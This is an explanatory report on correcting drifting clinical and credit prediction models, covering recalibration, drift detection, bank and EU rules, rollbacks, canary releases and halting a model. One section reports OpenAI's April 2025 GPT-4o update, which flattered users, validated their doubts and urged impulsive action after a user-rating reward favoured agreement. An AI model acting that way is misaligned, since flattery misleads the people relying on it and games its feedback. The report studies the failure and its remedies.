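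Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this procedure and several fixed policies on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to US patients from 2007 to 2009 and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each update used only the latest quarter's patients, about 456 people, of whom about 60 died. They then tested the updated model on the next quarter's patients. They measured overall error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better.

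| Policy | Numbers re-estimated per update | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Shift the intercept and rescale the slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Closed testing procedure | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 |
| Refit in full | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

The full refit re-estimated the most parameters but did not reduce overall error, and it ranked patients worse than the unchanged model. The refits failed mainly for lack of data. Sixty deaths are too few to estimate 15 parameters reliably, and in seven of the 24 quarters one of the model's risk factors did not appear in any patient. With two years between updates, and so eight times as much data, the refit matched recalibration's Brier score of 0.114, and its AUROC recovered to 0.601.

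The closed testing procedure gave less protection than its design suggests. With one quarter of data per update, it selected a full refit five times out of 24, which worsened its results. With two quarters, it never selected one. Testing for the smallest sufficient change also requires a reasonably large sample, which a hospital that has just noticed drift may not have.

The study's results favour recalibration because deaths fell from 17.8% of patients in the earlier period to 13.2% in the later one, and lowering the intercept is the natural repair for such a change. That reason may not hold elsewhere. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found the same pattern in simulations where only the event rate changed. The model's intercept drifted, but its ranking and slope held up. When nothing changed, updating left calibration slightly worse than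 doing nothing, so even a small correction can make calibration worse if the model didn't need it.

Schnellinger and colleagues also updated the model with one-year outcomes from one quarter's patients and tested it on patients from the next quarter. A real transplant programme would have to wait a year for those outcomes. Their comparison of policies is still informative, but a programme that copied the quarterly schedule would be correcting its scores with older data than the study used.

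### Finding the right data for a correction

A correction fitted to data from before the drift will be too weak, while one fitted only to the last few weeks may rest on too few cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a sliding window of 2,000 patients for a COVID-19 model. A fixed-size window is simple, but it doesn't account for when the drift began.

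Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, built a detector that uses the data to choose the window of recent cases for updating a model. It maintains a curve relating predicted risks to observed outcomes and adjusts the curve slightly after each new outcome. A patient's calibration error is the gap between their predicted risk and the risk on the curve. The detector tests whether the run of recent errors can be split into an older part and a newer part with a clearly larger average error. If so, it raises an alarm, discards the older part and returns the newer part as the data for an update. In simulations, the windows it returned contained mostly cases from after the drift began.

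For a sepsis alert, such a detector might raise an alarm in June and return the cases since mid-April, and the hospital would fit its correction to those cases. The detector can only use patients whose outcomes are known, so any delay in learning those outcomes delays the alarm. Its alarm also doesn't distinguish drift from data corruption, so the hospital would have to rule out a faulty data feed before fitting the correction.

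In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the detector on models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using ten years of records covering 1.74 million operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals. After each alarm, a second test identified the most conservative change that would improve performance on new patients. The options ranged from no change, through an intercept shift, to a flexible curve, but did not include refitting the model. The mortality model needed two corrections over the ten years, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

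### Overlays and the US guidance for banks

Banks also use overlays, which are adjustments that staff make to a model's output based on their judgement or on information the model lacks. Overlays need no outcome data. Suppose the largest employer in a town announces that it will close. A lender's model uses income and debts, which haven't changed yet, so it still gives applicants there an average default risk of 5%. Based on past closures, the lender's managers expect 8%, so they add 3 percentage points to every score from the town. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, it will now also refuse applicants whom the model scored between 7% and 10%.

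An overlay can take effect months before the first default, when the lender has no outcomes to recalibrate on. But it is based on a guess, and it applies equally to a nurse in the town and a worker at the closing plant. A sensible lender would give it an end date and replace it with a correction estimated from outcomes once there were enough of them.

US regulators accept the whole range of responses without ranking them. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk since 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, a bank whose model strays from expected performance would generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The agencies also mention overlays for models that no longer perform as expected, and they leave the choice to the bank's policy. The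 guidance therefore allows the smallest sufficient change but doesn't recommend it.

The agencies put more weight on who checks the choice. They call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, notes that the new guidance puts less emphasis on keeping validators organisationally separate from developers. The agencies now hold that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, regardless of reporting lines. Small teams may welcome that, but a validator who works closely with the developer may find it harder to object to a convenient overlay.

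SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation is finished, for example when a business need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank could use this route for a hurried redevelopment as well as for a small correction, but the small correction has the advantage of leaving less to validate.

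The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, writes in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of such systems. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

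### Permission for model changes in the European Union

EU law is stricter for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. These banks must use the resulting ratings in their lending decisions, so a change to the model can affect borrowers. Under a 2014 regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change. It must give two months' notice of some smaller changes and can report the rest afterwards.

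The European Banking Authority (EBA) proposed in March 2026 to reduce the number of changes that need permission. The EBA (2026) said that long approval times had delayed banks' repairs to deficient models, the same complaint that led to PCCPs for medical devices. The European Commission must endorse the new rules before they take effect. The EBA's page *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* lists them as not yet applicable, so the 2014 categories still apply.

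The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) distinguishes between model changes much as the statisticians' ladder does. A bank would still need permission for a fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network, and for other changes that fundamentally alter how the model ranks borrowers or distributes them across risk grades. A recalibration that follows an improvement in data quality would no longer need permission, only advance notice. Recalibration would still fall under the rules, because the draft counts it as a change to the rating system even if the only reason for it is newer data.

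Any change would still need permission if it sufficiently lowered the risk-weighted exposure (the amount lent, adjusted for risk) in the bank's capital calculation. For a model covering €10 billion of this exposure, a change would need permission if it cut that figure by at least 15%, to €8.5 billion or less, or if it cut the whole bank's total by 1.5%. A drop of 5% in the model's own figure would require two months' notice. A change that raised the figure to €12 billion would cross none of these thresholds, even if the higher risk estimates led the bank to refuse many more applicants. The thresholds are meant to stop banks from holding too little capital, and they offer borrowers little protection.

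The draft also prevents a bank from splitting one material change into several small ones to avoid review. It counts modifications of the same nature together, except changes phased in over more than a year under a plan the bank has given notice of. The preference for small changes needs such a rule because a series of modest corrections can add up to a different model.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, now assesses changes to credit models after banks implement them rather than before, a change it announced in March (ECB, 2026). Since 1 October, banks have been able to use material changes shortly after submitting a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). The ECB can still make a bank wait for an on-site investigation in sensitive cases, Zawya reports. Banks can now repair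 a faulty model sooner, but some redesigned models will be in use before the ECB has finished examining them.

### Lost ranking

Recalibration keeps everyone in the same order (as long as b is positive), so it cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank people. Suppose the invented sepsis alert caught 400 cases a month when it was new, with 1,200 false alarms. After drift, the hospitals could lower the threshold until it caught 400 again, but if its ranking had deteriorated, nurses might have to answer 1,800 false alarms. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't avoid this, because applying a fixed threshold to recalibrated scores produces the same alerts as applying some other threshold to the old scores. Catching 400 cases with fewer false alarms would require a model that ranked patients better.

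In the surgical study, Davis and colleagues found that recalibration kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia in line with observed rates but did not restore the models' original accuracy, the share of patients they classified correctly. For readmission, it restored both calibration and accuracy. Good calibration after a correction therefore doesn't show that the model works as well as it once did. In the LendingClub audit, however, new models ranked borrowers barely better than the old ones, which supports correcting the existing model. An operator can find out which situation applies by fitting a new model offline and comparing its ranking with the current one's.

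### Changes in who receives treatment or credit

A small correction can change many decisions, but it changes them all in one direction. If the hospitals double everyone's odds and keep the alert threshold at 33%, the alert will fire for everyone whose old score was at least 20%. Every patient who triggered it before still does, so the alert won't miss any sepsis case that it used to catch, and the only new errors are false alarms. A refit can miss some cases that the old model caught while catching others that it missed. This difference is probably the best argument for trying recalibration first.

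People may still object when the correction changes decisions about them. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with a predicted default risk above 12%, then finds that defaults have risen and multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5. Applicants who used to score between 8.3% and 12% are now above the limit, although nothing in their own records has changed. If the lender raised the limit to 17% to compensate, it would approve the same people as before and knowingly accept more defaults. Which is better depends on the costs of each kind of error, which the formula doesn't include, so whoever approved the original limit should approve the new one.

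The readmission model shows the danger of recalibrating without changing the threshold. Without correction, its sensitivity rose over the years. Recalibration improved its accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below the starting level. This is probably because readmissions had become less common, falling from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the uncorrected model overstated the risk and flagged more patients. Recalibration lowered the scores, and fewer patients reached the 8.8% threshold. A hospital that used the flag to arrange follow-up calls would have had better risk estimates but missed more of the patients who were readmitted.

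### Subgroups

A single correction for all patients can also make predictions right on average but wrong for a particular group of patients. Suppose a hospital group admits 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them to cancer wards, and its alert predicts an average sepsis risk of 5% on every ward. The rate then doubles to 10% on the cancer wards and stays at 5% elsewhere, so there are 550 cases instead of the predicted 500. An intercept shift that raises the average prediction to 5.5% on every ward would correct the total, and the alert would pass a check of overall calibration. But it would predict 55 cases on the cancer wards, where there are 100, and 495 elsewhere, where there are 450.

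Davis and colleagues found that correcting their models for the whole population had mixed effects on the gaps between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen further for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both but did not close the gap. Recalibration also improved that model's calibration more for men than for women. The researchers think this is probably because men accounted for about 91% of the operations and so dominated the data used for each correction. In the readmission model, the accuracy gap between women and men had grown, and recalibration returned it to about its original size.

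The obvious remedy is to give the group that the model fails its own intercept, which adds only one number to re-estimate. This would work for the cancer wards, but a US lender could not do it by race or sex, because the law bars it from using either in a credit score. Small groups also take longer to collect enough outcomes for a reliable correction, so the patients whom the overall correction serves worst may wait longest for their own.

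## The case for going back to an earlier version

An update meant to correct drift can make a model worse. For engineers who run large online services, the standard response to a bad update is to restore the last version known to work and then look for the cause. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes this as normal practice at Google, where a team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release "rolls back first and investigates the problem second".

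The argument for rolling back before looking for the cause is that finding a cause takes time, and the harm continues until somebody acts. Suppose an update to a sepsis alert cuts the number of cases it catches from 400 a month to 350. Hospitals would miss about 35 more cases if they left the update running for three weeks while developers found and repaired the fault, but only one or two if they restored the previous version within a day.

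Developers often prefer to "roll forward", which means releasing a quick patch on top of the faulty version. Hilton advises against this when the fault is serious, because people make mistakes when they write and test a fix under pressure. Google has repeatedly seen hasty patches fail to solve the problem or make it worse. Even a patch that works can expose other faults, because the patched version has skipped the usual testing. The previous version has at least been through review and months of use.

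### Faults that a rollback can remove

A rollback reverses only the changes an update made. If an update caused the sepsis alert to drop from 400 detected cases to 350, restoring the previous version brings detection back to 400. But if the hospitals last retrained the alert a year ago and the drop came from changes in their patients since then, the previous version would probably catch 350 cases or fewer, because it was trained on even older admissions. If the hospitals have never updated the alert, they have no earlier version to restore.

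Going back to an earlier version can make sense when old conditions return. A model fitted before a pandemic may suit post-pandemic patients better than one retrained during the pandemic. But hospitals would have to check this on current patients, because the old version's age doesn't show how well it fits them.

The hospitals can separate the two cases by running the previous version on current patients' data without showing its alerts to staff. If it catches 400 cases, the update caused the drop and they should restore the old version. If it also catches about 350, the cause is drift or a faulty data feed, and rolling back would not help. A result of 380 would suggest, once chance is ruled out, that the update accounts for 30 of the 50 lost cases and something else for the other 20. Confirmed diagnoses would take up to two weeks, but the hospitals can check sooner when and where the drop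 began. If it began on the day of the update, and only on the wards that received it, the update very probably caused it.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, which compares the three responses experimentally, describes rollback as most important when an operator has mistaken data corruption for drift and retrained on the bad data. The operator also has to repair the data feed, because the old version still depends on it. In the paper's design, a rollback triggered by corrupted data also blocks further retraining until the inputs look normal again or a long time limit expires.

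### What the operator has to restore

A model's output depends on more than its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To roll back, the operator also needs the matching code that prepares the inputs, the thresholds that turn scores into decisions and, for a language model, the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message.

Restoring one part of a system without the others can be worse than leaving the faulty version in place. Suppose an update doubled the odds behind every sepsis score, and the hospitals raised the alert threshold from 20% to 33% so that the same patients would trigger it. If they later restored the old model but left the threshold at 33%, the alert would miss every patient the old model scored between 20% and 33%. The failure would be easy to overlook because the alert would still fire for the sickest patients.

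The inputs may also have changed since the old version was in use. Hilton gives the example of a release that requires a new column in a database. If engineers change the database and then find that the release is faulty, they can restore the old software, but nobody has tested it with the new database. The sepsis alert would have the same problem if a laboratory began reporting white-cell counts in a new field and the hospitals retrained the model to read it. The old version would still read the old field, which would now be blank.

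Hilton's solution is to add an intermediate release. For the sepsis alert, it would work like this:

1. The hospitals install a version that gives the same scores as the current one but can read either field.
2. The laboratory switches to the new field.
3. The hospitals install the retrained model.

If the retrained model does badly, the hospital can return to the intermediate version without asking the laboratory to undo anything. But it has to plan this before the laboratory switches, and it may not hear about the switch in advance.

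Other systems can also depend on something that an update removes. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a Google payments outage in March 2022. Engineers removed every use of a database field from the code, then deleted the field. One part of the system, which received updates slowly, was still running older code that needed the field, so customers could not complete transactions. An old clinical model brought back after a year in storage could fail in the same way.

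An earlier version is not always a good one. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released the second version of its widely used sepsis model in November 2022. The first was a regression model with fixed coefficients, and several independent evaluations had found that it performed poorly, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The second uses a large set of decision trees and trains on each hospital's own patients. If the second version drifted, a hospital could not assume that the first was safe to return to. A version is "known to work" only if somebody has measured its performance, preferably in the same hospital.

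### Canary releases and parallel runs

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update with a canary release, in which a small share of live cases goes to the new version while the rest stay with the current one. The operator withdraws the new version if it does worse. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a web service whose new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing that version to all traffic causes a 20% error rate, while releasing it to 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point.

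The operator has to track each version separately, because an extra 1% of errors could easily pass for ordinary variation. Google also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing its performance before and after, since many of the measurements change over time anyway. This warning is especially relevant to drift. If a hospital retrained its alert because performance was falling, then compared this month's new version with last month's old one, it might blame the new version for a decline that would have happened anyway. Running both in the same month avoids that mistake.

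A canary release is less useful for a sepsis alert than for a web service because missed cases of sepsis are rare, hard to notice and slow to confirm. A 5% canary of the alert would cover 500 admissions a month, including about 25 cases of sepsis. The current version would catch about 20 of them and a version with 70% sensitivity would catch 17 or 18, but chance alone typically moves the count by two either way. The hospitals could run the canary for a month, wait two more weeks for diagnoses and still not know which version was better.

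A larger canary would settle the question sooner but expose more patients to the faulty version. Google suggests using several stages, with a small first stage to catch obvious failures such as crashes and later stages large enough to reveal subtler problems. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* applies a two-stage canary to retrained models. It checks the quality of the inputs immediately but compares accuracy only on cases whose outcomes have arrived. In a hospital, the first stage could catch a version that raises an alert for every patient or receives blank laboratory values, but not one that misses one more case in every ten.

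Operators can also copy the live data to the new version and discard its output, which Google calls traffic teeing. The hospitals could test the new sepsis alert this way on all 10,000 monthly admissions without affecting anyone's care. With 500 sepsis cases to compare, a drop from 400 detections to 350 would be easy to see. This seems the better first test for a medical model. Its main weakness is that nobody acts on the new version's alerts, so the hospitals would not learn whether nurses trusted them or had time to answer them. The hospitals could then run a canary on a few wards.

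The operator may also keep two complete systems ready, one with the old version and one with the new. Engineers call this a blue/green deployment. The operator can then roll back without downtime by redirecting traffic to the old system, but has to pay for twice the equipment.

### Triggers and authority

Staff who are tired or attached to an update may wait too long to withdraw it, so reliability engineers set the conditions for rollback beforehand. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments define warning and stop thresholds, and that every update have a responsible approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan.

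The hospitals could use a fast trigger and a slow one for rolling back the sepsis alert. On the first day, they might restore the previous version if the number of alerts on the updated wards differed from other wards by more than a set amount, or if too many inputs were missing. Two weeks later, they could restore it if sensitivity had fallen by more than a set limit. Google cautions that overly strict limits stop good releases, and that engineers may start to ignore or disable a check that gives too many false warnings. It suggests using the few measures that best reflect harm to users, probably no more than a dozen.

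Somebody also needs the authority to roll the model back. Hilton writes that nobody at Google treats a rollback request as an attack on the team that made the release, and nobody will question one as long as the record describes the problem. Such authority is harder to arrange in a hospital, where a nurse may notice the fault at night and the manufacturer may control which version runs. The FDA raises rollback with manufacturers only as a suggested question in an appendix, so a hospital that wants the power to revert would be wise to put it in the contract.

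Both Google publications recommend rehearsing. Hilton advises a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks to do it "just because", while the current release is healthy and the team can return to it if something breaks. Walcer and colleagues recall a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when engineers tried a risky way to reduce the system's load and set off a cascade of failures. They concluded that a remedy should be no riskier than the fault warrants and that people should practise it before an emergency. A hospital would struggle to justify using an older alert on patients for practice, but it could restore the old version on a copy of the live data and check that its scores match those on record.

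### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the best-documented rollbacks of an AI model involved GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

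OpenAI followed with a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT a year earlier. For each update, developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

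The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this new signal probably rewarded agreement. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

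OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The results suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

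OpenAI has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch, and some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' vague unease against good test results. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

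The reversal took several days:

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI used a small forward fix, a new system prompt, as a stopgap. This reduced much of the harm within hours, while the company restored the previous version slowly enough to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty model for roughly three to five days, depending on when the update and the rollback reached them.

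Rollback suited this case well because the update had caused the fault and the previous version had been in use only days earlier, so ChatGPT's users had hardly changed. OpenAI could restore the previous version before understanding what had gone wrong, and it was still investigating when it published its longer account. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, because OpenAI had combined all the changes into one model. Google recommends small, self-contained releases partly because they are easier to reverse.

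The A/B test was in effect a canary release, and it failed because it measured how much users liked the model. If users enjoy flattery, that measure will favour a sycophantic version. A larger trial would have shown the same approval with more confidence. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

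Most of OpenAI's remedies concerned the decision to release. It promised to treat problems with personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also admitted it had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

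The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's explanation to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. In his blog post of the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he judged that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B trials over the testers. That criticism is fair in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can judge how many good releases a tester's veto would have stopped.

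### Tesla's driver-assistance update of October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes how it dealt with a faulty update by combining a rollback, a partial shutdown and a quick repair. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla had sent the new software to cars in the limited early-access group for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta).

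The update could interrupt communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran inconsistently and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles. As a result, some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason, which put them at risk of being hit from behind.

Owners began to report the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available software version, or did both. By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a corrected version. They tested it overnight and began installing it on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and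 it knew of no crashes or injuries. By 29 October, when Tesla first filed with the regulator, all but 17 of the 11,704 vehicles it then listed had the correction.

The lasting remedy was therefore a forward fix, written and tested in about a day, which is the kind of hurried repair that Hilton distrusts. It worked because the engineers had found a specific software fault and could check that it no longer occurred. Temporary measures had also reduced the danger while the engineers worked. OpenAI had no single fault to fix, because GPT-4o's sycophancy came from the combined effect of several changes in training. Retrained clinical and credit models are more like GPT-4o, so their operators have better reason to roll back and wait.

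Limiting the release to the early-access group also helped, because it kept the fault from reaching other Tesla owners. Switching off emergency braking as a stopgap prevented false braking, but it left cars without automatic braking in a real emergency.

### Faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that served the models. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives the company's account:

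| Fault | Began | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Corrected the routing from 4 September |
| Wrong settings made some servers produce stray Thai or Chinese characters, or errors in code | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code for choosing each next word exposed a fault in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | Rolled back between 4 and 12 September, then replaced the method |

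None of these faults came from retraining, so restoring older weights would not have helped. Anthropic had to reverse settings and code instead.

Finding the faults took much longer than reversing them. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic did not immediately connect the new complaints with that change. Undoing the change would presumably have brought the share back down, but the original fault would have remained.

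Rolling back first is of little use to a team that doesn't yet know which change to reverse. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different equipment. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the faults.

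The compiler fault also shows why engineers still have to investigate after a rollback. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely next word. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, and rolling back hid it again. Anthropic then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of selecting likely words, and worked with the compiler's developers on a permanent repair. If it had stopped at the rollback, an engineer who later removed the workaround could have brought the problem back.

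A similar episode in the spring of 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the tool worse without changing the models' weights. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A company that kept old weights but no record of its prompts and default settings could not have undone the first or third change.

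### Hospitals and lenders

There seems to be no detailed public account of a hospital or lender restoring an earlier version of a predictive model after a bad update. Some have probably done so without publishing it, but the evidence that rollback works comes mainly from software companies, where failures are often easier to see and engineers control the whole system.

The nearest case in credit is the Equifax error of 2022. The CFPB found that the company had introduced "test code" into a live server that ran scoring models, the sort of fault a rollback can remove. Equifax says it put a fix in place on 6 April, about three weeks after the error began. The fix may have restored the old code or corrected the new code. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that the company later agreed to pay $725,000 in a settlement with New York's attorney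 general.

Equifax also had to send lenders updated scores, because fixing the server did not help people it had already scored wrongly. Lenders might have refused some of them or charged them more. An operator that rolls back a credit model therefore needs a record of which version scored each applicant, so it can find the people affected and reconsider their cases. A hospital can likewise run recent patients' data through the restored alert and check on those the faulty version missed, if treatment could still help them.

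### Whether easy rollback encourages careless releases

Reliability engineers favour having a rollback plan, even though a team that can reverse an update in minutes may test it less thoroughly and rely on users to find faults. Hilton notes that Google now assumes every release may contain a bug, however good the testing, so a team without a rollback plan leaves its mistakes in place for longer. Walcer and colleagues add that long gaps between releases make it harder to tell whether a change is safe, and argue that frequent releases cause fewer surprises if teams test them properly.

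This reply is persuasive for a web service, where a failed request usually delays a user by a few seconds, but it is weaker for a sepsis alert. If an update cut detections from 400 a month to 350 and the hospitals took two weeks to notice, they would already have missed about 25 more cases, and rolling back could not undo that. Frequent small updates would also give the hospitals less time to measure each one before the next arrived. An operator of a high-stakes model should therefore have a rollback plan but test each update as thoroughly as if rollback were impossible.

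After reversing updates to their models, OpenAI made it easier for testers to block a launch, and Anthropic added gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. Both companies could reverse their updates because they ran the models on servers they controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

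## The case for stopping use of the model

A rollback helps only if an earlier version still works. If none does, or if nobody yet knows which version to trust, the operator can stop using the model.

The argument for a halt is that a model's approval rests on evidence that drift can make out of date. A committee that approves a sepsis alert has seen how it performs on certain patients with certain equipment. Once those have changed enough, the committee's test results no longer show how well the alert performs. It may still work, but nobody has evidence that it does. On this view, the operator should have to show that continued use is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous.

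The burden of proof matters because evidence arrives late. Suppose the hypothetical sepsis alert starts behaving oddly on 1 March. The hospitals won't have a full count of March's missed cases until mid-April. If drift is reducing detections by 50 a month and they leave the alert on until somebody proves it is failing, they will miss about 75 more cases in those six weeks. If they switch it off until it is shown to work, staff will have to find every case of sepsis unaided. A lender could wait a year or more to learn whether its model is failing.

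If applied strictly, the principle would leave few models running. All four clinical models that Kopanitsa followed got somewhat worse within two years. A workable version has to depend on how much conditions have changed and how much harm an error does. The MHRA group allows for temporary suspension after sudden, large drift, which fits this version.

### Legal duties to stop

The EU's AI Act makes part of this position law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can decide not to use the system, override its output or stop it "in a safe state". This allows a hospital to stop an alert but does not require it to.

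Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The Act requires a suitable level of accuracy throughout a system's life, so a badly drifted model could fall short, although drift is not itself a breach. Even if the model does fall short, the provider may be able to repair it instead of stopping it.

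Article 26 sets a stricter rule for the hospitals and banks that use these systems. They must suspend use if they have "reason to consider" that the system may present such a danger even when they follow the instructions. Because this is a lower bar than proof of harm, it is the closest the Act comes to putting the burden of proof on the operator.

None of these three articles applies yet, because an amendment postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*Article 113 entry into force and application*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

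Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already in use before those dates will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. This gives a bank whose old credit model has drifted an awkward incentive to leave it alone, because rebuilding it might bring it under the Act and its duty to suspend the model.

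The EU's medical device rules already require a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a device that doesn't conform to them. EU data-protection law generally lets a loan applicant ask for a person to review a fully automated refusal, but it doesn't require the lender to stop using the model.

In the United States, a manufacturer can recall a device by correcting it in place, for instance with a software patch, or by removing it. A hospital may therefore keep using a recalled alert while it waits for the patch. The manufacturer must report either step to the FDA within 10 working days if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device and tell hospitals to stop using it, though only if the agency finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. This puts the burden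 of proof on the regulator, and advocates of a halt would want the reverse.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the level of alerts "felt untenable".

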